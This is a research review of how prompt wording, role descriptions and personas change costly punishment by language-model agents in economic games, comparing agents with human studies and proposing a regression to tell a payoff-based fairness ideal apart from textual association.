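# How wording, roles and personas change punishment by language-model agents

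## Choosing the game and listing what the prompt can change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Researchers now have these models play games that economists designed for human volunteers. A model used this way is a language-model agent. It receives the rules as text, and its reply counts as its move. In several of these experiments, agents gave up some of their own earnings to reduce those of a player who had divided money unfairly, much as many people do.

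The agent may be applying a fairness ideal, a standard for dividing payoffs that it uses in the same way whenever the payoffs are the same. Or it may be showing textual association, picking an action because the wording resembles text in which people chose or approved that action. An experimenter can try to distinguish these explanations by rewording the game while keeping every payoff the same. This requires a simple game and a list of every part of the prompt that can be reworded.

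### Four forms of costly punishment

Punishment is costly, in the economists' sense, when the punisher gives up some payoff to lower someone else's. A rule can mention punishment without meeting this definition. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), a study of language-model agents that drew up rules for simulated societies, agents in 30 deliberation runs proposed many rules containing "penalty" or "punishment", but none had one agent give up payoff to reduce another's. The rules were administrative adjustments for the simulation software or an overseer to carry out. An agent can also give up some of its own payoff to take away someone's points under a prompt that doesn't mention punishment. Here, "sanction" means the act of costly punishment, whatever it is called.

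In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who punishes a bad offer by rejecting it also gives up their own share. *Punish the Perpetrator or Compensate the Victim?* reviews earlier work in which human responders often reject offers below 20% of the total. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) adapted the game by asking language models for the lowest offer, out of 100 points, that they would accept. In this game, the more unfair the offer, the less the responder loses by rejecting it. If the responder rejects an offer of 10, it loses 10 points and the proposer loses 90, whereas if it rejects an offer of 40, it loses 40 and the proposer loses 60. An agent that rejects the 10 and accepts the 40 might care about fairness, or might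 just be responding to how much it would lose.

Second-party punishment removes that link, because the victim punishes in a separate step, using its own points. In Li and Shirado's version, two players start with 100 points each, and each may give 50 to the other, who receives double that amount. The model is told that it gave and its partner did not, which leaves it with 50 points and its partner with 200. It can then remove 30 of the partner's points by giving up 6 of its own.

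In a public goods game, a whole group faces the problem. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a standard version in which four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one token earns the group 1.6 and costs the contributor a net 0.6. In the sanctioning stage, players see what the others put in and may assign each of them up to 10 points, where each point costs the sender 1 token and the target 3. *Social norms and human cooperation*, by Fehr and Fischbacher, reviews a human experiment in which most players were contributing nothing by the tenth round. Contributions jumped to 65% of the endowment once players could punish, and later reached almost 100%. A punisher who stays in the group may therefore profit from punishing. Fehr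 and Fischbacher doubt that this motive explains much of the punishment by people, since punishment was only slightly weaker when groups were reshuffled after every round, but the same may not be true of language models.

In the third-party punishment game, an allocator divides money with a recipient who cannot refuse the division. An observer, whose earnings do not depend on the division, may pay to reduce the allocator's earnings. Without the observer, this is the dictator game, a common test of generosity.

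### Why the observer should be an outsider

Researchers use a third party to remove motives for punishing other than enforcing a norm. Fehr and Fischbacher, whose work on the method includes *Third party punishment and social norms* (2004), argue that an anonymous observer who will never meet the players again has nothing to gain by punishing. If the observer pays to punish anyway, a norm is the most likely reason. *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* adds that victims may punish out of spite or to defend their status, and that using a third party separates those motives from prosocial ones. But in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, people punished less often as third parties than as victims, and spent less when they did.

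Language models do not always follow the human ordering. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials of each game, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose the sanction in 13 trials as the victim and in 98 as the third party. This does not show that GPT-4o is impartial, because the games also differ in offence and wording. The partner withholds a gift in the second-party game, while a participant takes points from someone else in the third-party game. The second-party prompt also has a "Penalty phase" label, which the third-party prompt lacks. Still, the gap is large enough that a sanctioning rate (the share of decisions in which the agent chooses the sanction) from one form of the game cannot be assumed to hold in the other.

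### One decision in two wordings

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple third-party game. Player 1, the allocator, and Player 2, the recipient, jointly earn 30 points on a small task. Player 1 then decides the split, which ranges from 15:15 to 20:10 in Player 1's favour. The agent is Player 3, an observer with 10 points. It can accept the split or give up between 0 and 9 points to cut Player 1's earnings to zero, which leaves Player 2's earnings unchanged.

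With the 20:10 split and a cost of 3, the prompt could describe the sanction as "punish Player 1" or as "reduce Player 1's earnings to 0".

| Choice | Player 1 (allocator) | Player 2 (recipient) | Player 3 (observer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| "Punish Player 1" | 20 − 20 = 0 | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| "Reduce Player 1's earnings to 0" | 20 − 20 = 0 | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

The bottom two rows are identical, so an agent that considers only how much each player ends up with has no reason to sanction under one wording and accept under the other.

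Unlike "punish Player 1", the wording "reduce Player 1's earnings to 0" specifies the size of the sanction. If the rules elsewhere in the prompt spell out the consequence, both versions contain the same information and the comparison is fair. If they don't, an agent given the word "punish" has to guess how much Player 1 will lose, and a difference in its answers could come from that guess.

This sanction is also an odd remedy. Player 1 goes from 10 points ahead of Player 2 to 10 points behind, and the three players' total drops from 40 to 17. Player 3, the observer, starts 10 points poorer than Player 1 and finishes 7 points richer, so simply disliking being behind could lead to the same choice. The design does have the advantage of varying unfairness and the cost of punishing separately, whereas the ultimatum game links them. Liu and colleagues crossed six splits with ten costs, which gives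 60 decisions per agent.

### Frames, and the model that reads them

A frame, such as either of the two wordings above, is one way of describing a decision whose actions and payoffs stay the same. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts the best-known human example. People cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma (a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating) when it was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Wall Street game".

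In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models with downloadable weights and separated changes of form, which present the same information differently, from changes of content, which alter what the agents are given. Listing the same two actions in reverse order is a change of form. Relabelling them as acting fairly and exploiting is a change of content, because the new labels imply that one action is right and the other wrong. Changes of form shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 testable comparisons and changes of content in 56 of 111, although the content group also included settings such as group size and temperature.

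The word "punish" changes the prompt's content under this division because it implies that Player 1 did something wrong. An agent might reasonably treat that as a hint about local standards. A sharp increase in sanctioning under "punish" would therefore be evidence against the agent following a fairness ideal that depends only on payoffs, but it wouldn't prove that the agent was blindly matching words.

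A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the task and that the model reads on every turn. Instruction tuning is extra training that turns a base model, which only continues the text it is given, into one that follows requests. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Sampling temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next fragment of text. At values near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time.

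These details affect the result. In Li and Shirado's third-party game, the reasoning model o1 sanctioned in 59 of 100 trials and GPT-4o in 98. Teo found that raising the temperature spreads a model's answers more widely around one typical answer but doesn't produce the mix of player types found in a human sample, so a hundred runs of one model are more like a hundred draws from a single player than a hundred people.

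### The layers of a prompt

The action label is the word or phrase that names the sanction. Teo wrote four versions of the sanctioning stage of the public goods game, in which players could "punish", "deduct from", "charge" or "assign points to" one another. In every version, a player spent 1 token to remove 3 from another player. The label usually appears in more than one place. In Teo's prompts it appears in the verb, the name of the units and the sentence promising anonymity, and all of these have to change together. Even the most neutral label, "assign points", has its own connotations, since it could suggest a reward until one reads the next line.

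A role description is text about the position the agent holds in the game. Liu and colleagues' agents were Player 3, but a prompt could also call the same position "observer" or "judge". Roles often come with goals. Teo's competitive version of the public goods game cast participants as rivals and also gave each agent the goal of maximising its own earnings. If behaviour changes under that prompt, the role, the goal or both could be the cause.

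A persona gives the agent an identity, such as an age, traits or motives. It can be only a few words long. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) compares "a generous decision maker" with "a selfish decision maker" in the system prompt and keeps every other word of a dictator game the same. Liu and colleagues used much more detailed personas, building each agent from the age, gender and five psychological scores of a real participant. One of the scores measured sensitivity to injustice as an observer, which is very close to the behaviour under study. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), an agent with a persona faced an 18:12 split and a cost of $5, chose to punish, and explained the choice by its "high moral identity" and altruistic tendency. With personas like these, an agent that explains itself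 this way may be applying a standard of fairness or only repeating its character description.

The surrounding instructions cover everything else about the situation, such as the cover story, the stated purpose and any extra task. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) includes a public goods game retold as a community project, which calls the groups that can sanction "Accountable" and those that cannot "Independent" but keeps the mechanics the same. Liu and colleagues asked some agents to report their emotions before deciding, and those agents punished more than agents who were not asked. Ordinary paraphrase also belongs in this layer. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) used several neutral rewordings of each dictator-game task alongside its different system prompts, which helps show how much answers vary when nothing of interest has changed.

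The prompt also sets the answer format, which is easy to overlook. It may require a bare number, a choice between Option A and Option B, or a line in a fixed pattern, and it has to list the options in some order. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions lowered the cooperation rate of one model, Qwen3-14B, by 58 percentage points. Li and Shirado's second-party and third-party prompts both list the sanction first, as Option A. Some of GPT-4o's 98 sanctions in the third-party game might therefore be due to position, but it sanctioned 13 times in the second-party game, which has the same layout. This suggests that position isn't the only cause.

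### What a frame might move

The obvious outcome to measure is how often the agent sanctions. Liu and colleagues' game can measure no other sanctioning outcome, because the sanction has one size and one possible target. Li and Shirado's third-party game has the same limit. If a frame made agents harsher without making them sanction more often, neither game would show it.

To measure severity, the game needs a sliding scale, such as Teo's 0 to 10 points per player. To measure whom the agent punishes, it needs more than one possible target. Frequency alone can badly mislead, because an agent that punishes constantly is not enforcing fairness if it punishes the generous players. In Teo's public goods games, three of the six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model directed more punishment at players who had contributed more, while the largest size leaned towards punishing low contributors. Teo treats the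 pattern as unstable, partly because it shifted with the wording.

The remaining outcome is what other players do afterwards. In people, watching a sanction can change views of what is normal. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, found that observers were more likely to regard unfair division as unusual and unacceptable after third-party punishment than after second-party punishment. Among language-model agents, however, Bin Tareaf found that the option to punish lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison, and that the heaviest spenders on punishment had the largest falls. Later contributions are a poor measure of the decision to sanction. Teo's main comparison of the four action labels uses final-round contributions, so it can show whether a group cooperates less when the sanction is called "punishment", but not whether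 any agent sanctions more often because of the word.

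## Setting the human comparison

Human volunteers change how often they punish when an experimenter redescribes a game and leaves the payoffs alone. If a language model also punishes more often under one wording than another, that alone does not show that it has no standard of fairness. A model's results therefore need a human comparison before anyone reads much into them.

### Rejecting an offer or reducing a payoff

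The closest human parallel to giving an action a new label comes from the ultimatum game. In *Costly Punishment in the Ultimatum Game Evokes Moral Concern*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017) gave every responder the same 3:1 division and varied how they described the sanction. In their first experiment, 400 American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, imagined that another player had kept $75 of $100 and offered them $25. One group could accept or reject the offer. The other group could keep the $25 or pay it to reduce the other player's payoff by three times as much. Rejecting the offer and paying the $25 both leave the two players with nothing.

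The second experiment used real money, with 50 cents offered out of $2. The third used imagined money again and corrected a flaw in the first two, where the "reject" version described the consequence as not receiving money and the "reduce" version described it as losing money. People dislike losses more than missed gains, so that difference alone might have made them less willing to reduce. The third experiment used the word "lose" in both versions.

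| Experiment | Money | Sanctioned under "reject" | Sanctioned under "reduce" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined $100 | 41% of 195 | 20% of 197 |
| 2 | Real $2 | 39% of 66 | 24% of 102 |
| 3 | Imagined, both versions say "lose" | 32% | 20% |

The gap in the third experiment just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .053). It is smaller than the gap in the first experiment, 12 percentage points against 21, but with about 100 people per group, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. The safest reading is that "reduce" lowers the sanctioning rate by 10 to 20 percentage points, and that talk of losses may account for part of that drop.

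Eriksson and colleagues think the explanation is moral. Paying to reduce someone's payoff looks like harming them, whereas rejecting an offer looks like turning down a bad deal that happens to hurt the other side. In the first experiment, 26% of those who declined to reduce said that declining was the morally right thing to do, and nobody who declined to reject gave that reason. In the third, participants said more often of reducing (14%) than of rejecting (5%) that it wasn't their role to punish. In two further experiments, each with 200 new people, participants judged the two acts instead of making the choices themselves. Two-thirds saw reducing as an angry attempt to punish, against 37% for rejecting. On a five-point scale of moral rightness, the median rating was 2 for reducing and a neutral 3 for rejecting.

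This evidence fits the explanation but does not quite prove it. Participants gave their motives after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons, and the people who rated the actions had not taken them. The relabelling also changed the action as well as the verb, because a responder who rejects never takes the money, while one who reduces pays out money already in hand.

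Neither version called the sanction "punishment", although *Playing with words* (Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 2022) describes the two labels as "payoff reduction" and "costly punishment". "Costly punishment" is Eriksson and colleagues' own term for both actions. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2024) gives the labels correctly but reverses the moral result, reporting that people found reducing the more acceptable of the two.

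### Calling the offence cheating

An experimenter can also keep the sanction the same and rename the offence. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) did this with 98 people in one experiment and 93 in another. Each person played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each time with a new partner whose photograph appeared on the screen. The partners were in fact computer programs, and half of them defected. One group chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and the other between "A" and "B". Two cooperators earned 10 cents each, and two defectors earned nothing. A lone defector gained 20 cents while the partner lost 10.

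After every round, the participant could spend up to 9 cents, and each cent spent took 10 cents from the partner. The confirmation button was labeled "Punishment" in both groups, so the name of the sanction did not vary between them.

Some people may punish whatever happens, and Mieth and colleagues wanted to separate that habit from a response to the offence. They assumed that nobody has a particular reason to punish after both players have cooperated, so the punishment rate in those rounds gives a general bias, *b*. When the participant cooperated and the partner defected, the chance of punishment is then

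*P* + (1 − *P*) × *b*,

where *P* is the probability of punishing because of the defection. Suppose people punished 50% of lone defectors and 5% of fellow cooperators. *P* would be (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.47.

The moral labels raised *P* in both experiments. They also raised what Mieth and colleagues call hypocritical punishment, in which someone who has just defected punishes a partner for defecting. They had no detectable effect on the general bias, or on punishment of cooperators by defectors. The word "cheat" therefore made people harsher towards the players it described, rather than more punitive in general.

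The effects were small. For the punishment of lone defectors, the effect size *w*, where 0.1 is conventionally small, was 0.11 in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second. The analysis treats 20 choices by one person as if 20 different people had made them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The first result (p < .001) would probably remain significant after correcting for this, but the second (p = .007) is less likely to.

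A further complication is that a partner who presses "I cheat" has done something slightly different from one who presses "B", because the first knew what the move was called and chose it anyway. Someone who judges by intentions has good reason to punish the first partner more. The same problem would arise in a third-party game that labelled the allocator's options "share fairly" and "exploit".

In the two experiments, a morally loaded name for the offence increased punishment, while a name for the sanction that drew attention to its harm decreased it. Not every rewording changes punishment. Mieth and colleagues review two earlier studies of public goods games in which punishment was the same whether the decision was described as giving or as taking. They also review a study in which calling an ultimatum-game proposer "selfish" led to more rejections.

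### How far one word can move a choice

*The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) came closer to changing only a single word. Its 567 participants played a simplified dictator game in which they could either keep 50 cents or let a stranger have it. Depending on the group, the options were to steal or not steal, take or not take, demand or not demand, give or not give, donate or not donate, or boost or not boost. In the "boost" version, 5.0% let the stranger have the money, compared with 29.5% in the "steal" version.

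Most of that range comes from the extremes. "Steal" produced more generosity than every other word, but "take" and "give" did not differ significantly, nor did most other pairs of milder words. A separate group of 221 people rated how right or wrong each option sounded. The more the ratings of a version's two options differed, the more generous the original participants had been under that version, although this pattern rests on only six words.

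The dictator game also helps to rule out the explanation that a label works by changing what people expect their partner to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a friendly name for the game may lead people to cooperate because they expect cooperation, without caring any more about their partner. A dictator has no such expectation to act on, because the recipient cannot do anything. Neither does a responder in the ultimatum game or the observer in a one-off third-party punishment game, since both move last. If a label changes what any of these players do, it must work some other way, such as by changing how they see the act or what they think is normal.

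### Why instructions say "deduction points"

Experimenters have long known that wording can affect punishment, and many try to keep loaded words out of their instructions. In *Third party punishment and social norms*, almost two-thirds of observers punished allocators who broke the norm of equal division. Fehr and Fischbacher's instructions never used "punish" or "sanction". They said that observers could assign "deduction points" to the other players, each of which cost the observer one point and the target three. If the instructions had said "punish", a sceptic could have replied that the word implied that someone deserved it.

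The drawback is that people given bland instructions may interpret the task in their own way. Mieth and colleagues warn that this interpretation can differ from the researcher's by an unknown amount, and that a clear label at least puts everyone in the same situation. Eriksson and colleagues doubt that neutral language is worth pursuing at all, because people responded differently to "reject" and "reduce", even though researchers already regarded both words as neutral. That conclusion seems too strong, since "deduction points" can carry less moral weight than "punish" while still carrying some. But the different responses do mean that an experimenter cannot treat an agent's behaviour under one bland phrase as its true behaviour.

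Bland instructions may also be harder to follow. Ramalingam, Morales and Walker (2018) gave players of a public goods game more examples and explained how contributions benefit others. These players contributed more and targeted their punishment better. A label that makes the rules easier to understand could similarly change behaviour without changing anyone's sense of fairness.

### Punishing because the experiment seems to ask for it

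Even without the word "punish", an observer who reads about an unfair division and is then given only one tool, which cuts the allocator's earnings, can guess what the experiment is about. When participants do what they think the researcher expects, psychologists call it experimenter demand.

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, argue that the standard third-party game invites punishment. The observer can only punish or do nothing, so careless answers can only increase the amount of punishment recorded. Many experiments, including Fehr and Fischbacher's, also use the strategy method, in which observers say in advance how they would respond to each possible division. Observers who see a list of increasingly unfair divisions may feel that their answers should vary too, and they can vary only how much they punish. Pedersen and colleagues also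 worry that punishing may be a way to look good, since the other players learn what the observer did; that people who respond to an imagined offence may overestimate how angry a real one would make them; and that reports of anger may partly reflect envy of the allocator's winnings.

They built a game to avoid all of this and ran it with undergraduates at the University of Miami. Three players started with $5 each, and a computer posing as one of them took either $4 or nothing from another. The participant was either the victim or a witness. In the next round, everyone started with a new $5, and the participant could give money to the first-round taker, do nothing, or remove money at a cost of 25 cents per dollar. No third player was watching, and the instructions did not mention punishment.

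Of the 65 people who saw the $4 taken, 2 removed at least $4 from the taker, as did 13 of the 61 victims. Eleven witnesses paid something to hurt the taker, but the typical witness did nothing. Witnesses of unfairness reported more envy than witnesses of fair treatment, but no more anger.

Pedersen and colleagues described the same game to people online and asked them to imagine playing it. Of the 137 who imagined being the witness, 22 (16%) said they would remove at least $4, compared with 3% in the real game. This difference could matter for language models, because an agent with no money to lose is always playing something like the imagined version. However, the online participants were older and were not students. Among Miami undergraduates who imagined the game, 5 of 85 (6%) said they would remove that much, which is not far from what their fellow students actually did.

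The redesign changed many things at once, and Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show which changes mattered. Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, tested two of them separately by varying how much money observers had and whether they used the strategy method. Observers with less money reported more envy, but neither change significantly affected punishment, which was associated with anger and not with envy. These results are good evidence about envy and the strategy method, but they don't settle whether people punish partly because the game offers them nothing else to do.

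Demand doesn't make everyone punish, though. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had representative samples of 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States play six games, one of them with a third party. The games used the strategy method and offered no way to reward anyone, yet 42% of the British and 45% of the American participants never punished. Among those who did, the choices fitted a wish to even out payoffs better than a wish to change anyone's behaviour. There is therefore no single human punishment rate for a model to match, and an average rate doesn't show that a large group never punishes.

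### What label sensitivity leaves open

The label changed how often Eriksson and colleagues' participants sanctioned, so at least some of them were not following a fairness ideal that depends only on payoffs. They probably still had a standard of fairness. Some who refused to reduce a payoff said that doing so was wrong or that it wasn't their place. A person can consistently believe that unfair divisions are bad and that private individuals shouldn't fine people for them. That standard covers both the division and how someone corrects it, and a label can change which part seems to apply.

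The same could be true of a language model, so a change in its sanctioning rate cannot by itself show whether the cause is a broader standard of this kind or textual association. Mieth and colleagues' results suggest that it is more useful to look at whom the agent punishes, because their moral labels increased the punishment of defectors but did not change the punishment of cooperators. If the word "punish" made an agent sanction equal splits as readily as unequal ones, a standard of fairness would be a much less likely explanation.

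The size of a change is also hard to compare between models and people. In Eriksson and colleagues' first experiment, 41% of one group sanctioned and 20% of the other. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 21% of people would have chosen differently under the other label, and up to 79% would have chosen the same. A single model behaves more like one of those people than like the whole group. If it was close to indifferent, a change of label could move its rate from 0 to 100%, which would be no stranger than a human participant switching.

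## Deciding what would count as a fairness ideal

To interpret a change in the sanctioning rate, an experimenter needs to know how the agent weighs unfairness against cost under each wording. A small regression can estimate this. Before collecting data, the experimenter can also use the regression to write down what each explanation of the behaviour predicts.

### A baseline and two slopes

The regression is

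logit Pr(sanction) = a_f + b_f·u − c_f·k

Pr(sanction) is the probability that the agent chooses the sanction. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of sanctioning divided by the probability of not sanctioning. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of 2.2, and 99% has a logit of 4.6. The unfairness of the split is u. In Liu and colleagues' game, u can be the number of points the allocator keeps beyond an equal share, which is 0 for a 15:15 split and 5 for 20:10. The cost of the sanction is k, and the frame is f.

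The remaining terms describe the agent under that frame. The baseline, a_f, is the logit of sanctioning an equal split when the sanction is free. It serves much the same purpose as the general bias in Mieth and colleagues' analysis. Each point of unfairness adds b_f to the logit, and each point of cost subtracts c_f. Dividing b_f by c_f gives an exchange rate, the number of extra points of cost that offset one extra point of unfairness.

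Suppose an agent has a = −4, b = 2 and c = 0.5 when the prompt says "reduce", and that changing the word to "punish" raises a to −2 but leaves b and c the same.

| Split and cost | Sanctions under "reduce" | Sanctions under "punish" |
|---|---|---|
| 15:15, free | 2% | 12% |
| 18:12, cost 3 | 62% | 92% |
| 20:10, cost 3 | 98.9% | 99.8% |

The word adds 2 to the logit in every row, but it raises the probability by 10 percentage points for the equal split, 30 for 18:12 and about 1 for 20:10. An experimenter who tested only 20:10 would conclude that the word made no difference.

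A frame can also make an agent's answers more erratic without changing its preferences. In that case a, b and c all shrink towards zero in proportion, and the exchange rate does not change. A change in the exchange rate is therefore better evidence of a changed standard than a change in b_f alone.

### Four explanations and their predictions

If the agent has a fairness ideal, a, b and c should be the same in every frame, apart from the variation that any paraphrase causes.

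Textual association predicts that a_f changes with the word. If "punish" makes the sanction more likely because of the words that appear near it in the training text, it should do so even for an equal split, where nobody has done anything wrong. Equal splits are therefore especially informative, and an experiment without them can estimate a_f only by extrapolation. A subtler association is harder to detect. The word "punish" might strengthen the agent's reaction to an uneven division, because the two often appear together in text, and that would raise b_f instead.

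The agent may also read the frame as information about what is wanted, taking "punish" as a hint that some allocators deserve it. Such an agent should sanction unequal splits more often under "punish", but not equal ones, so only b_f rises. If it concludes that the experimenter wants to see sanctions, a_f rises too, as it does under textual association. To separate the two explanations, every version of the prompt can give the same account of what the experimenter expects. An agent that was using the word as a hint would no longer need it, so the gap between the wordings should close, whereas a gap caused by textual association should mostly remain.

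The last explanation is a memorised rule, such as "punish anything other than an equal split". Economists have written about these games for decades, so the training text contains plenty of material from which a model could learn such a rule. The rule would be stable, with the same a, b and c in every frame. It would also be crude, because the punishment would not depend on how unfair the split was, or probably on what the sanction cost.

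| Explanation | Equal split, sanction renamed "punish" | Unequal split, sanction renamed "punish" | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness ideal | No change | No change | Carries over to unfamiliar games |
| Textual association | More sanctions | More sanctions | Gap remains when the prompt states what is expected |
| Frame as information | Usually no change | More sanctions | Gap closes when the prompt states what is expected |
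| Memorised rule | No change | No change | Breaks down in games that the rule does not fit |

By definition, a fairness ideal depends only on payoffs, so an agent that has one must respond the same way when only the wording changes. An agent that fails this test may still have a broader standard of fairness. Passing isn't sufficient to show a fairness ideal, because an agent following a memorised rule would also pass, as would one that accepts every split or one that sanctions every split.

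A fairness ideal requires at least that b be clearly positive, so that the agent sanctions unfair allocators and spares fair ones. It is less clear that c must be positive too, since someone who would punish an unfair division at any cost still seems to have a standard, if an uncompromising one. Weak sensitivity to cost is a reason to suspect a memorised rule, but a case that the rule doesn't fit is a better test. Suppose the recipient already holds 10 points before a 30-point division. A 20:10 split then leaves both players with 20. An agent that cares about final payoffs should accept it, while an agent that punishes anything other than 15:15 would sanction it. The test is imperfect, because an agent might think that the allocator needn't consider what the recipient earned earlier.

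### How punishment responds to unfairness and cost

The largest body of evidence on b and c comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested 1,017 Chinese adults and 4,068 agents on the 60 combinations of split and cost. The agents came from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the reasoning model o3-mini, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and the reasoning model R1. Each model supplied one agent for each human participant. Every decision involved a new pair of players. A point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants, so even the most expensive sanction cost them little more than one US cent.

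People punished in 35% of decisions, o3-mini in 68%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, DeepSeek-V3 in 82% and GPT-3.5 in 86%. These rates include the equal splits, which make up a sixth of the trials, so an agent that punished every unequal split and no equal one would punish in 83% of trials.

The coefficients of the regression, which covers every combination of split and cost, give the following punishment rates:

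| | 15:15, free | 16:14, free | 16:14, cost 9 | 20:10, free | 20:10, cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 39% | 9% | 84% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 70% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 35% | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 97% | 85% | 99% | 90% |

When punishment was free, people's punishment rate rose as the split became less fair: 20% at 15:15, 39% at 16:14, 69% at 17:13 and just over 80% from 18:12 onwards. For the two DeepSeek models and o3-mini, almost all of the increase came between 15:15 and 16:14, after which the rate had hardly any room left to rise.

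Liu and colleagues suggest that these models fall back on a learned rule, "punish unfairness", and adjust it very little to circumstances. DeepSeek-V3 fits this memorised-rule explanation almost perfectly. It never punished an equal split, but when an allocator kept 16 points and gave 14, it gave up 9 of its 10 points to punish them in 92% of cases. The prompt could also explain this jump, because agents read in it that 15 points might be fair and that other allocations were "not absolutely fair". An agent that followed these instructions literally would behave the same way. Liu and colleagues also argue in the same discussion that the choices do not come from a fixed rule, because asking agents about their emotions changed how often they punished. Both claims can be true only if the rule is less fixed than the jump suggests.

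They conclude that the models were less sensitive to cost than people were, but this needs more qualification. It is mostly right in percentage points. With a 20:10 split, raising the cost from 0 to 9 lowered the human rate by 52 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 10. But R1 started at 99%, where even a strong effect barely changes the percentage. On the logit scale, the two reasoning models responded to cost at least as strongly as people did, with slopes per standard deviation of −1.01 for o3-mini and −0.97 for R1, against −0.81 for people.

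These models differ from people in their response to unfairness, which was about twice as steep as people's for o3-mini and two and a half times as steep for R1. One extra point of unfairness offset about 2 points of cost for people, 3.5 for o3-mini and 4.5 for R1. So these models do give cost less weight relative to unfairness, because b is large rather than because c is small. These figures are rough, since much of the models' b comes from the single step between 15:15 and 16:14, and a straight line fits such a sudden jump badly.

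The table also shows o3-mini making something like a trade-off between the cost of punishing and how unequal the split was. At a cost of 9, it punished 35% of 16:14 splits and 82% of 20:10 splits. A rule of punishing every unequal split would give the same rate for both.

GPT-3.5 is the clearest failure, although it had the highest overall punishment rate. It punished 42% of equal splits when punishment was free and 83% when it cost 4 points.

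The models were also easier to predict than people. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the split, the cost and each participant's or agent's reported emotions. It predicted 77% of human choices and 88% to 99% of the models' choices, depending on the model. One would expect this from agents that follow a simple policy, whether or not that policy counts as a fairness ideal.

A smaller experiment used nearly the same game. *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProSim, a simulation system whose agents have demographic profiles and personality scores. In the experiment, 104 agents and 54 people played 60 rounds, and five models in turn produced the agents' decisions. The recipient's share of $30 ranged from $10 to $15, and the cost of punishing ranged from $0 to $10. The prompt included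 the same sentence about fair allocations and addressed the agent as "the judge".

DeepSeek-V3 again punished nearly every unequal split and largely ignored the cost. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, punished often but distinguished less between mild and severe unfairness. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, rarely punished and responded to neither unfairness nor cost. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents are sensitive to both, which overstates Qwen's sensitivity to either and DeepSeek-V3's sensitivity to cost.

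The results for GPT-3.5 are harder to reconcile with the larger study. In ProSim, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished unfair splits, left fair ones alone, and had average punishment rates close to the human rate. In Liu and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 punished more than twice as often as people did and also punished equal splits. The games have almost the same payoffs, and two researchers worked on both papers. The personas, the name of the agent's position and the questions about emotion all differed, and the model version may have differed too. Nobody knows which of these differences mattered, but the conflicting results are a reason not to treat one estimate of a, b and c as a property of the model.

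Both experiments called the sanction "punish" throughout, so each estimates the agent's behaviour only in that frame. DeepSeek-V3's tidy step could come from a fairness ideal, a memorised rule or the prompt's own definition of fairness, and data from one frame cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### One standard across several games

An agent with a fairness ideal should apply it in more than one game. Li and Shirado gave the same ten models three kinds of punishment decision, with 100 trials of each. The models form five pairs, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. For the ultimatum game, the figure is the average minimum offer, out of 100, that the model would accept.

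| Model | Ultimatum: minimum offer | Second-party sanctions | Third-party sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 6.8 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 7.6 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21.9 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.1 | 92 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 22.1 | 74 | 100 |
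| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 21.2 | 57 | 59 |

The prompts for second-party and third-party punishment both described the option as "remove 30 points" at a cost of 6, without using the word "punish". Every model sanctioned in at least 59 of its 100 third-party trials, so a strong association with the word "punish" cannot fully explain why language models pay to sanction. In the third-party prompt, however, one participant "took" from another, and that verb itself implies a judgement.

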